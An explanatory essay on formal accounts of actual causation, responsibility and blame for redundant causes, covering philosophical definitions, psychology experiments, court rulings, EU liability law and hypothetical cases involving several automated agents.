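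The effect of a preempted backup is less clear. In the model that includes the hits, Suzy's throw has degree 1, because holding Billy's hit at its actual value of 0 doesn't count as a change. But this means that his perfect throw would miss even if Suzy didn't throw. If we rule that out, we have to suppose that Billy didn't throw, which is one change, so Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) restates the definition so that k counts every variable in the smallest witness, including those that keep their actual values. Suzy's degree is then 1/2 whether or not we allow Billy's throw to miss.

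In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition". One problem is that it gives every change the same weight. Suppose one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support Mr. B. If the first voter can split the block of eight, the second has degree 1/2, because a single change, such as a 4–4 split, makes the three votes decisive. The degree would still be 1/2 if the second voter had one vote and the first had 1,000. Halpern considers weighting the variables, or using 1/2ᵏ so that the degree shrinks faster. He also suggests counting the ways in which an act could become critical. Three of the first voter's eight possible changes would make the smaller block decisive, so the second voter's degree would be 3/8.

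### From responsibility to blame

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. To allow for uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define an agent's *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent considered possible before acting:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × (degree of responsibility in situation s).

In their example, ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has which. The one with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. Each has degree of blame 1/10 because, as far as he knew, he had a one-in-ten chance of being the killer. If one of the nine had been wrongly certain that his bullets were live, his degree of blame would have been 1.

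Now suppose that all ten marksmen have live bullets and know it, and that all the bullets hit at once. To make one shot critical we have to remove the other nine, so each marksman's degree of responsibility is 1/10, and so is his degree of blame. A marksman who knows he is one of ten killers therefore gets the same degree of blame as one who is probably firing a blank but has a small chance of being the only killer.

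The degree of blame also depends on which beliefs we use. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has degree of blame 0 if those side effects kill a patient. A lawyer could argue for using the beliefs the doctor should have had, since the medical literature describes the danger. We can also use beliefs from after the event. Suppose Joe sprays insecticide on his field, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. Before Joe sprays, there is a 10 per cent chance that spraying will give Glenn a cold he would otherwise have avoided. Once Glenn has a cold, the chance that it did so is 1/3, because two out of three such colds would have happened anyway.

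Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other acts open to the agent, both of which they think moral judgements require.

### Three conditions

Besides control over the act and causation of the outcome, Beckers's schema for responsibility includes an *epistemic condition*, that the agent believed some other act would have avoided responsibility. Because this condition is defined in terms of responsibility, the schema is circular until we specify what the agent should have tried to avoid. Candidates include the harm itself and being a cause of it.

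Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, base responsibility on being a cause, using game theory and the NESS test to identify causes. They compare strategies by their *avoidance potential*, the number of feasible combinations of other people's choices in which the strategy would not cause the outcome. Someone is responsible if their strategy was a cause and a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential. In one of their examples, two snipers shoot a victim, and the second was going to shoot whatever the first did. The first is still responsible, because he could have avoided being one of the causes. But a driver who hands over a car at gunpoint is not responsible for a robbery the carjacker commits with it, because resisting was not a reasonable alternative.

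Braham and van Hees admit that their method has trouble with conditional plans. Suppose one assassin poisons the victim, and another plans to shoot only if the first has not. The second assassin's plan was enough to guarantee the death, so it counts as a cause, even though he never fired.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, focus on the harm itself. For an outcome O, they define the *degree of blameworthiness* of an act a relative to an alternative a′ as

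max(0, Pr(O | do(a)) − Pr(O | do(a′))) × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))] / N.

The first factor is how much more likely the act made the outcome. The second factor reduces the degree if the alternative would have cost the agent more. Here c is the cost of an act, and N is a number greater than any such cost. The larger N is, the less the costs matter. The act's overall degree is its highest degree against any alternative. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, the second factor can bring Bob's degree close to 0.

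Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not explicitly define responsibility, so Beckers builds a definition from their ideas, leaving out the costs. He also translates Braham and van Hees's conditions into structural equations. His own definition uses CNESS, a version of NESS that also considers whether the act's absence would have caused the outcome.

| Account | How the act must have caused the outcome | What the agent must believe another act would have lowered |
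|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees | Direct NESS | The probability of causing the outcome |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Modified Halpern–Pearl, counting parts of causes | The probability of the outcome |
| Beckers | CNESS | The probability of the outcome or, if that stays the same, the probability of causing it |

### Making a harm likelier without being likelier to cause it

Avoiding a harm and avoiding being its cause usually go together, but Beckers constructs a case in which they conflict. A bomb has three detonators, any of which can set it off, and two switches. The first detonator works if only the first switch is on, the second works if only the second switch is on, and the third works whenever the first switch is on:

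D₁ = S₁ ∧ ¬S₂; D₂ = S₂ ∧ ¬S₁; D₃ = S₁; B = D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ D₃.

Each of two assassins controls one switch. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on S₁.

| Second assassin's choice | If S₁ is on (0.6) | If S₁ is off (0.4) | Probability of explosion | Probability of causing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn S₂ on | D₃ sets off the bomb, and his choice is not a cause | D₂ sets off the bomb, and his choice is a cause | 1 | 0.4 |
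| Leave S₂ off | D₁ and D₃ set off the bomb, and his choice is a cause through D₁ | No explosion | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The second assassin turns S₂ on, the first leaves S₁ off, and the bomb explodes. The second assassin seems clearly responsible, since he knowingly raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, and the bomb would not have exploded without him. But his choice also lowered the probability that he would *cause* an explosion from 0.6 to 0.4, so he fails Braham and van Hees's condition on belief and is not responsible on their account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition gives the right answer, that he is responsible.

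The conflict depends on D₁, a detonator that never affects whether the bomb explodes because it works only when D₃ does. If we remove D₁, leaving S₂ off can no longer cause an explosion, while turning it on causes one with probability 0.4. The second assassin is then responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition. This supports Beckers's case against relying on the probability of causation alone, because a detonator that makes no difference to the explosion shouldn't decide who is responsible. But his own definition still uses that probability to break ties, so such a detonator could matter there too.

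### When everyone is certain

The outcome's probability isn't enough by itself either. Suppose the ten marksmen with live bullets are so well trained that each is certain the other nine will shoot and hit. Then for each of them,

Pr(death | do(shoot)) = Pr(death | do(hold fire)) = 1.

Nobody's choice makes the death more likely, so nobody is responsible under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition. Beckers calls that result unacceptable. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, all ten are responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause.

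Suppose each marksman thinks that each of the others has an independent 0.1 chance of missing. The chance that all nine miss is then 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Each marksman now makes the death slightly more likely by shooting, so he is responsible, but his degree of blameworthiness is only one billionth.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed the problem in an example where fish stocks collapse if more than a couple of fishermen fish without limit. When all the fishermen justifiably expect the others to overfish, each one's degree of blameworthiness may be far below an equal share of the blame, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find "somewhat disconcerting". They suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose degree of blameworthiness would be close to 1, and using Chockler and Halpern's measure to help divide the blame. They leave the details to further research.

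Their definition of intention doesn't solve the problem. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the act been unable to affect that outcome. A marksman who is certain that the prisoner will die anyway must have some other reason to shoot, such as his pay, so under this definition he doesn't intend the prisoner's death.

The gap also arises outside firing squads. Jiang and Naumov (2025) note in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that if responsibility requires having been able to prevent the outcome, group decisions often leave nobody responsible.

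### A two-part test

Beckers concludes that agents should first try to make the harm less likely, and should then avoid causing it if they can do so without making it more likely. An agent who performs act a meets his epistemic condition if there is an alternative a′ for which the agent believes that either

1. Pr(O | do(a)) > Pr(O | do(a′)), or
2. Pr(O | do(a)) = Pr(O | do(a′)) and Pr(a causes O) > Pr(a′ causes O).

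Each probability of causing O in the second part is calculated assuming that the agent performs the act in question. The second assassin in the bombing case meets the first part. Each marksman meets the second, because he is certain to be a cause of the death if he shoots and certain not to be if he holds fire.

Beckers's degree of responsibility compares the act with the best alternative. Among the acts that make the outcome least likely, take one that is least likely to cause it, and call it a″. If the agent is responsible, the degree is

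d = [Pr(O | do(a)) − Pr(O | do(a″))] + α × max(0, Pr(a causes O) − Pr(a″ causes O)).

In words, it is how much likelier the agent made the harm, plus α times how much likelier the agent was to be its cause. The weight α sets how much causing the harm matters, and Beckers doesn't give α a value.

| Case | Increase in the probability of harm | Increase in the probability of causing it | d |
|---|---|---|---|
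| Lone assassin, certain to hit | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + α |
| Second assassin in the bombing | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.6, counted as 0 | 0.4 |
| Each marksman who is certain of the others | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | α |

The degree of responsibility can be greater than 1. Each marksman has a degree of α whether the squad has two members or two hundred, so adding accomplices does not reduce a member's responsibility once each member is certain of the outcome.

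Agents' beliefs about each other still matter. Beckers imagines two assassins who both shoot. One is known to be reliable, and the other almost never goes through with it. Suppose they know each other's record and shoot with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The reliable assassin expected the victim to live if he held fire, so he scores 0.9 + α. The hesitant one expected the victim to die anyway, so he scores only 0.1 + α. Beckers cites experiments in which people's judgements follow the same pattern.

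### A machine that knows about another machine

Now suppose that two AI agents can each publish a patient's medical file, and that either publication would do all the harm. Agent 1 assigns probability q to Agent 2's publishing the file. They both publish at the same moment. Agent 1's degree of responsibility is

d = (1 − q) + α.

Agent 1's degree of responsibility is 1 + α if it was certain that Agent 2 would hold back, and α if it was certain that Agent 2 would publish. So a system that knows another will cause the same harm is still responsible, but to degree α, and Beckers leaves the value of α open. At α = 0, the system would count as responsible but to degree 0. If α is close to 0, an agent designed to minimise its degree of responsibility has little reason to hold back. Two such agents could each publish because they expect the other to, although there would be no harm if neither did.

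The definition also runs into trouble if Agent 2 publishes only when Agent 1 doesn't, and Agent 1 knows this. Write C for Agent 1's decision to publish, D for its copy going online, B for Agent 2's publication and E for the harm. The equations are

D = C; B = ¬C; E = D ∨ B,

which is the trainee assassin's model with the supervisor certain to be ready. If Agent 1 publishes, it causes the harm through D. If it holds back, the harm comes about through B, and CNESS counts holding back as a cause too, because that route is not part of the other. The probability of harm is 1 either way, and so is the probability of causing it. Agent 1 therefore meets neither part of Beckers's condition and is not responsible for a leak that it carried out. A trainee who knows about the supervisor escapes responsibility in the same way.

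If we leave D out of the model, so that E = C ∨ B, the route from publishing to the harm becomes a shorter version of the route from holding back. Holding back is then no longer a cause under CNESS, so Agent 1 is responsible to degree α, even though both models describe the same leak.

Beckers once made this kind of complaint about other definitions. Beckers (2019), in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, used plain NESS for the causal condition and defended it with a story about a man called Jones. Jones wants a patient dead and injects a medicine that he knows will cause a fatal allergic reaction. He doesn't know that the patient has a disease that would have been fatal without the injection. The equations are

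Reaction = Inject; Death = Reaction ∨ ¬Inject.

Beckers's intuition was that Jones is responsible, and NESS supports it by counting the injection as a cause, while counterfactual definitions do not. Many of these counterfactual definitions do count the injection as a cause if a hidden gunman who will shoot unless Jones injects replaces the disease. Beckers objected that an extra intermediate event should not be enough to make Jones responsible.

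The objection also applies to CNESS. In the disease version, not injecting leads directly to the death by a shorter version of the actual route, so the injection is not a cause and Jones is not responsible. In the gunman version, not injecting leads to the death through the gunman, so the injection is a cause and Jones is responsible. Beckers has a reason not to return to plain NESS, under which an assassin can be responsible for a death because he didn't shoot. But his 2023 definition does not give the verdict on Jones that he defended in 2019.

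Another difficulty comes from giving the outcome's probability strict priority. Suppose one marksman may shoot first, with a 0.999 chance of killing the prisoner. The others will hold fire if he shoots and are certain to kill the prisoner if he doesn't. He shoots and the prisoner dies. Because his shot lowered the probability of death from 1 to 0.999, he meets neither part of the condition and is not responsible, even if he was eager to kill. The same rule sensibly excuses a surgeon whose dangerous operation is a patient's only hope. Distinguishing the marksman from the surgeon seems to require considering their motives, and Beckers leaves intention to future work.

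### Whether a machine has control

Beckers assumes that agents always meet the control condition. He counts an AI system's action as under its control if the action results from the correct operation of the system's program. That standard is easy to meet, even for a thermostat. The condition excludes malfunctions, but "correct operation" is hard to define for a trained neural network, which can run exactly as its developers built it and still do something that none of them wanted.

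Braham and van Hees also require that agents can reflect on their beliefs and desires, respond to reasons and exercise some control over what they do. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* describes two ways of understanding control when assigning liability.

In the first sense, which this 2025 paper links to intention and culpability, the agent must have had "a free and voluntary choice". In the second, which concerns risk and negligence, the agent need only have "caused the relevant damage or injury". An AI system can meet the second requirement, but the control condition then adds nothing to the causal condition. Whether any system can meet the first depends on questions about free will that Beckers sets aside.

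How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. Beckers wants one that AI systems can use when they make decisions, and for that it may be enough that a system has several possible acts and can estimate their effects. Blame is a separate question, because Beckers treats responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for it. His definition therefore does not imply that anyone should blame Agent 1 for the leak.

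The patient may also want compensation, which Agent 1 can't pay. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) instead divides a fixed total of responsibility among the parties that deploy a system, according to what each contributed causally and could reasonably have foreseen. Institutions take on the rest. This approach has to settle how to divide the total when two companies' contributions were each enough for the harm, since under the but-for test neither company would be responsible, as before.

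## How people and courts judge redundant causes

At the end of a five-hour siege in London, three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. According to the post-mortem, he had wounds to the brain, heart and liver, and each could have killed him by itself. None of the three shots passes the but-for test, but the post-mortem listed all three wounds as causes of death. An inquest ruled that the marksmen had fired lawfully.

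*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) uses this case to introduce experiments on how people assign responsibility within groups. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, each marksman's degree of responsibility is 1/3. The barrister's is 1, because nobody would have fired if he had not aimed his gun.

### Acts that were each enough

Most of these experiments use team games, where the rules fix the causal structure. In one that Lagnado and colleagues review, four players each estimated the number of triangles in a picture, and under one rule the team won if at least one answer was exactly right. When several players were right, participants gave each of them some credit, but less as the number of correct players rose. Under the but-for test, none of them would get any. Chockler and Halpern's formula, 1/(k + 1), predicts the decline, but so does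 the simpler idea that people divide a fixed amount of credit among everyone who succeeded.

In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) separated these two explanations. In one of their games, a team of four wins if C and D both succeed at their tasks and at least one of A and B does too. After the team loses, participants say how much they blame A, who failed.

| Who succeeded | Changes that would make A's failure critical | A's degree of responsibility |
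|---|---|---|
| Nobody | C and D succeed | 1/3 |
| C only | D succeeds | 1/2 |
| B only | C and D succeed, B fails | 1/4 |

In the last two rows, participants blamed A more when C had succeeded than when B had, as the formula predicts. Dividing a fixed amount of blame equally among the players who failed would give A the same share in both rows, because three players fail in each.

However, this result doesn't favour the formula over every rival, because NESS and all three Halpern–Pearl definitions can explain why A gets less blame when B succeeds. In that case A's failure, like loading a gun that nobody fires, belongs to no set of actual conditions that was enough for the team to lose, so NESS and the two later Halpern–Pearl definitions don't count it as a cause. Only the original definition, which the formula uses, counts it as one.

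The formula also fails to predict one finding. When all four players failed, each was two changes away from being critical, but participants blamed C and D more than A and B. Zultan and colleagues suggest that people also count the ways a player could have become critical. C could have become critical in two ways, if D and A had succeeded or if D and B had, while A could have done so in only one.

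In their 2013 experiment, Lagnado and colleagues tested a second factor they call *criticality*, which is how important a player's contribution seems before anyone has acted. A player has full criticality if the team can't win without them. If any one of several players would be enough, they share the criticality equally. Forty people recruited online rated how responsible player A was for the result in teams of different sizes and with different rules. Their average ratings, out of 100, were as follows.

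| Held constant | Varied | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A's criticality | Two changes needed, one change, none (two situations) | 48, 58, 82 and 90 |
| Two changes needed | Lower or higher criticality | 31 and 54 |
| One change needed | Lower or higher criticality | 25 and 66 |

People's judgments depend on both the formula's degree of responsibility and criticality, meaning how much the team depended on a member from the start, and criticality can reverse the formula's ranking. Suppose all four members of a team fail. If one success would have been enough, A's failure passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all four had to succeed, the degree is only 1/4. But participants held A more responsible in the second case, where A was more critical.

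A model combining criticality with Chockler and Halpern's formula correlated with the ratings at 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the formula alone. Replacing the formula with the but-for test in the combined model lowered the correlation only to 0.89. The experiment is therefore better evidence for criticality than for any particular way of counting changes. But the but-for test alone can't explain why players whose success or failure made no difference were rated around 50 on average in the first row.

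None of the formal definitions of actual causation includes criticality, because criticality concerns what a person's role required rather than what happened. Lagnado and colleagues connect criticality to the legal idea of prospective responsibility, which covers duties to bring about good outcomes and prevent bad ones.

### When one of the causes breaks a rule

Participants in the team games judged who was responsible. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) asked about causation directly. In one of its stories, Billy and Suzy walk into a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. In one version the detector needs two people, and in another it needs only one, so either person's entry is enough. Billy either has permission to be there or has been told to stay out. Participants rated their agreement with "Billy caused the motion detector to go off"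 from 1 to 7.

The first experiment used four stories about breaking rules like this one and had 426 participants after exclusions. The second used four stories about statistically unusual events and had 370 participants after exclusions.

| What Billy, or the event, did | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Kept to the rules | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Was statistically unusual | 5.58 | 3.89 |
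| Was statistically normal | 4.58 | 4.67 |

When both causes were needed, people rated the one that broke a rule as more of a cause, as they do with the professor who takes a pen. When either cause was enough, they rated it as *less* of a cause. Icard and colleagues had predicted this reversal from a formula for the strength of a cause C:

strength = P(C = 0) × necessity + P(C = 1) × sufficiency.

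Here P(C = 1) stands for how readily people imagine C happening, which is greater if C is common or proper. Necessity is whether the effect would not have happened without C, with the other cause A held fixed. Sufficiency is how reliably C brings about the effect.

If either cause is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength of C is just P(C = 1), and a less normal cause is weaker. If both are needed, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is P(A = 1). The strength is then

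1 − P(C = 1) × [1 − P(A = 1)],

which rises as C becomes less normal. This formula also implies that the effect of one agent's norm violation depends on whether the other agent has violated a norm. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, found robust evidence of such an interaction, using 1,000 people for moral norms and 3,000 for norms of proper functioning.

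The reversal is a problem for formal definitions that adjust for normality in only one direction, such as Beckers and Vennekens's extended definition. Their definition correctly ranks the professor above the assistant when it took both missing pens to cause the shortage. But it would still rank the professor higher if one missing pen would have been enough, and these experiments suggest that people would not. The reversal is also hard to explain as a wish to blame whoever misbehaved.

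The second row of the table counts against the but-for test. When Billy kept to the rules, people were more willing to call him a cause if his entry was redundant (4.18) than if the alarm depended on it (3.37). Halpern's modified definition also gives the opposite order, since it makes Billy a full cause when both entries are needed and only part of a cause when either is enough. But an average of 4.18 is near the middle of the scale, so it doesn't show firm agreement that he caused the alarm. Participants also rated Billy alone, so the experiment did not test whether they would have preferred to name the pair. *Plural causes*, a 2026 study, links causes with more than one component to Halpern's definition.

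### When somebody else would have done it

Preemption cases include a backup who never acts. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked 50 people about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. One person from each trade helps, and they build the ship. Each helper had between zero and three other villagers who could have replaced them. Participants rated each helper's responsibility from 0 to 100.

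The more possible replacements a helper had, the lower the rating, and the first replacement made the most difference. Wu and Gerstenberg's model uses the probability that at least one replacement would have stepped in. If replacement i is available with probability pᵢ, this is

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

In Beckers and Vennekens's framework, a preempting act scores 1 under Production however many backups there are. Under Dependence, its score is the probability that no backup would have acted, which is 1 minus the replaceability. People's ratings fell between these two scores. In the fitted model, an irreplaceable helper gets about 88, and a helper whom someone else would certainly have replaced gets about 60. People seem to have given most of the credit for doing the work and less for being hard to replace.

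Participants disagreed in a way that the average does not show. The replaceability model best fitted the judgments of 32 of the 50 participants. A model in which all three helpers are equally responsible best fitted those of the other 18, and one participant explained that "they all had the same importance". These 18 participants' judgments largely match the results of applying Production.

Another 50 people gave similar answers about gears in a machine, which suggests that the pattern isn't only about moral credit. The paper originally reported assigning people to the two versions at random, but Wu and Gerstenberg's *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'* says that the first 50 participants got the villagers and the next 50 got the gears. This weakens comparisons between the two groups but doesn't affect the results within each. A second experiment varied how likely the replacements were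 to be available, and this also changed people's ratings, so they were not simply counting the replacements.

These ratings measured credit for a good outcome, but people use the same reasoning to excuse harm. Wu and Gerstenberg describe an experiment by Falk and Szech in which more participants were willing to have a mouse killed for a fixed sum when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. A trader can reason that someone else will make the deal anyway.

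Being replaceable doesn't always reduce a person's responsibility. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) gave 90 people in the UK a story in which Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica, who dies of her injuries. The attack probably wouldn't have happened without Adam, who might have hired someone else in Ben's place. Participants still attributed more of the causation to Ben (58 per cent) than to Adam (42 per cent). They divided blame more evenly, with 54 per cent for Ben and 46 per cent for Adam.

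In an earlier experiment by Gantman and colleagues, people held the person who made a decision more responsible than the person who carried it out. Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that this is because the person who carried it out was easier to replace. The two results are opposite, and the formal definitions don't resolve this because they don't rank two links in the same causal chain.

Carrying out the harm also seems to matter when one of the agents is a machine. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a human and an AI system swapped the roles of giving instructions and carrying them out. In the scenarios with a medium level of agency, participants attributed more causality and blame to whichever did the hacking.

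### The but-for rule in court

Courts have a reason to care about how ordinary people judge causation. Cheung and colleagues quote a British case, *Stapley v Gypsum Mines*, according to which causation "must be decided as a properly instructed and reasonable jury would decide it".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the usual legal account, which divides causation into two requirements. The first is *cause in fact*, which courts normally decide with the but-for test. The second limits liability for remote or unforeseeable consequences. Conventional wisdom regards only the first as truly about causation.

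In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court required the but-for test. Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to a man who died after taking several drugs. The law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the drug. Expert witnesses said that the heroin had contributed to the death, but they could not say that the man would have lived without it. The Court held that contributing to the death was not enough, relying on the ordinary meaning of "results from".

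Nobody had shown that the heroin in Burrage's case would have been fatal by itself, so the case differed from that of the two assassins. The Court left open whether an act that was sufficient by itself could count as a cause without passing the but-for test.

Macleod (2019), in *Ordinary Causation*, tested the Court's claim about ordinary meaning on nearly 1,500 people eligible for jury service. The survey used short stories modelled on several statutes, including the one in Burrage's case. Each story had four versions, in which the factor at issue was

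- necessary and sufficient for the outcome,
- necessary but not sufficient,
- sufficient but not necessary, or
- neither.

According to Marcia McCormick's review in Jotwell, a sizeable majority found causation even where the factor was neither necessary nor sufficient. Sufficiency affected the answers much more than necessity did. Most people seemed to be asking whether the factor was a *substantial factor*, a looser legal test that some courts have used. The minority who disagreed were just as confident that their reading was the only right one.

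The results count against the but-for test as an account of ordinary speech. They fit the NESS test better, because under that test a factor can count as a cause even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient by itself. But "substantial" could also mean "large", and the NESS test does not measure a factor's size.

The main American exception to the but-for rule is in section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs. If two or more acts occur and each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm "at the same time", each counts as a factual cause. The section covers the two assassins but not preemption, because Billy's stone alone would have broken the bottle slightly later than Suzy's did, and the trainee assassin's supervisor never performed the required second act.

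Another way to handle preemption is to ask whether the act made the harm happen sooner. Johnson's *Cause-in-Fact After Burrage v. United States* (2016) discusses one rule that makes defendants liable if they hasten the harm "even by a moment" and another that makes them liable if they "contribute" to it incrementally. The table compares the hastening rule with the but-for test and section 27.

| Person | But-for test, ignoring timing | Hastening rule | Section 27 |
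|---|---|---|---|
| Each simultaneous assassin | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| Suzy, whose stone arrives first | Not a cause | Cause | Does not apply |
| Billy, whose stone arrives late | Not a cause | Not a cause | Does not apply |
| Trainee with a slower supervisor | Not a cause | Cause | Does not apply |

A court that uses section 27 together with the hastening rule gets all four right. The combination fails if the backup is perfectly timed, like Billy's Smart Rock, which would have broken the bottle at exactly the moment Suzy's rock did. Suzy's throw then doesn't make the bottle break any sooner, so the hastening rule doesn't apply. Section 27 does apply, because either throw alone would have broken the bottle at that moment, but read literally it makes Billy a cause as well as Suzy. To exclude him, the court has to consider production, by looking at which rock actually hit the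 bottle.

Bavli (2018), in *Counterfactual Causation*, writes that the problem of multiple sufficient causes has pushed legal standards of causation into "ambiguity and disarray".

### Thousands of causes

The UK Supreme Court relaxed the but-for test in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), which concerned businesses that had closed during the Covid pandemic. Some of their policies covered losses caused by a disease within a certain distance of the premises, often 25 miles. The insurers argued that cases near any one business made no difference, because the government would have imposed the same national restrictions in response to cases elsewhere.

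The same argument would apply to every other area, so no area's cases would have caused the restrictions. The court rejected the argument and held that every case that had occurred by the time of a restriction was an equally effective cause of that restriction. The judges compared the cases to 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single push is necessary or sufficient, but each one helps to cause the fall.

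The NESS test gives the same result, and under Halpern's modified definition each push is part of a cause. The timing condition also handles late preemption. An infection that occurred after the government had acted was not a cause of the government's action, even if the infection would have been reason enough to act.

The court also overruled an earlier decision about a New Orleans hotel. Hurricanes had damaged both the hotel and the surrounding city, and either kind of damage alone would have kept guests away. The earlier decision had applied the but-for test, so the hotel could not recover losses that the damage to the city would have caused anyway. Two of the judges who overruled it had taken part in the original decision, Lord Hamblen as the judge and Lord Leggatt as an arbitrator.

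The 2021 ruling was about what particular insurance contracts meant, so it did not replace the but-for test in English law generally. An insurer agrees to cover certain risks for a premium, which makes it easier to hold the insurer liable on a weaker causal link than a court would require before blaming somebody for a death.

### Harm involving AI systems

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault, but the injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

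The directive makes the causal link easier to prove in two ways. The court must presume the link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. It must also presume the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. Manufacturers can rebut either presumption.

These rules help when nobody can tell what an AI system did, but they do not settle cases where two systems are each known to have done enough to cause the harm. Suppose two companies' defective programs control the same hospital pump, and each orders a fatal dose at the same moment. The patient's family can prove both defects and rely on the presumption against both companies. But each company can reply that the other's program would have killed the patient anyway. The directive does not define "causal link", so whether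 this reply works depends on the national court's test. It would succeed for both companies under a strict but-for test and fail for both under a rule like section 27.

The directive's rules on multiple parties do not resolve this, because they apply only once the court has decided that the company's product was a cause. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A third party's act that helped to cause the damage also does not reduce a company's liability.

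The rules would not help the patient whose medical file two AI agents publish at the same moment, because the directive does not cover an invasion of privacy by itself. The proposed AI Liability Directive might have been more relevant, as it dealt with claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. The proposal included a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. However, the claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage, which is in doubt when a second output was equally harmful.

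Courts have sometimes given up on tracing individual harms. Wright and Puppe cite a 1989 New York case about DES, a drug that many companies had sold for use in pregnancy and that later harmed some of the children. The victims often could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken, so the court made each company pay in proportion to its market share. A company still had to pay if it proved that it had not supplied a particular victim's mother, because exempting it would have upset the proportions. A similar rule could work for interchangeable AI products if they cause many similar injuries. It would be less useful for a single death at a single pump, because there would be no large group of victims over which the companies' shares could even out.

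## Redundant causes in systems of several automated agents

Suppose two software agents look after the same company's servers. Each wrongly concludes that a customer database is out of date, and each sends a command to delete it. The first agent's command arrives a few milliseconds early, so the second agent's command finds nothing to delete. Write C1 and C2 for the commands, X1 and X2 for the deletions they carry out, and L for the loss of the data:

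X1 = C1; X2 = C2 ∧ ¬X1; L = X1 ∨ X2.

Every variable except X2 is 1. These equations are the same as those for Suzy, Billy and the bottle except for the variable names, so each definition gives the same results. Neither command is a cause under the but-for test. Under the other definitions, the first command is a cause because it did the deleting, and the second is not because it came too late.

| Definition | First agent | Second agent | If the log shows only the commands |
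|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Not a cause | Not a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Production | Cause | Not a cause | Both are causes |
| Hall's reductions | Cause | Not a cause | Both are causes |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Cause | Not a cause | Each is part of a cause |
| CNESS | Cause | Not a cause | Both are causes |

In the last column, the log doesn't record which command caused the deletion, so the equation reduces to L = C1 ∨ C2. As with the file server that refused Bob's request, the number of culprits depends on what the model includes.

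### Two checkers who miss the same fault

Now suppose that an agent writes a faulty update and two checking agents review it. Either could have stopped the release, but both miss the fault. With F for the fault, M1 and M2 for the misses and H for the harm, the equation is

H = F ∧ M1 ∧ M2.

If either checker had caught the fault, there would have been no harm. Each miss therefore passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The company had a redundant safeguard, but the misses were not redundant causes, because the harm required both. Someone defending either checker could say that the other should have caught the fault, but not that the harm would have happened anyway.

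If the company's approval rule blocks a release only when both checkers object, the equation becomes H = F ∧ (M1 ∨ M2). Each miss is now enough to let the fault through, so neither passes the but-for test, although the checkers have behaved exactly as before.

Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, describe a partly automated car that resembles the first version. With an obstacle on the road, the car crashes only if the human driver and the driving assistant both keep going. They relate causes to strategies by asking which group of agents could have prevented an outcome while the others acted as the model prescribes. Under the first approval rule, each checker could have prevented the harm alone, whereas the two deleting agents could have saved the database only together.

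### When agents act in sequence

Agents usually act many times, and each choice depends on what the agent has seen so far. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applied definitions of actual causation to such sequences. The processes in the title are models in which several agents act step by step and each sees only part of the situation. An agent's *information state* contains whatever its next choice depends on.

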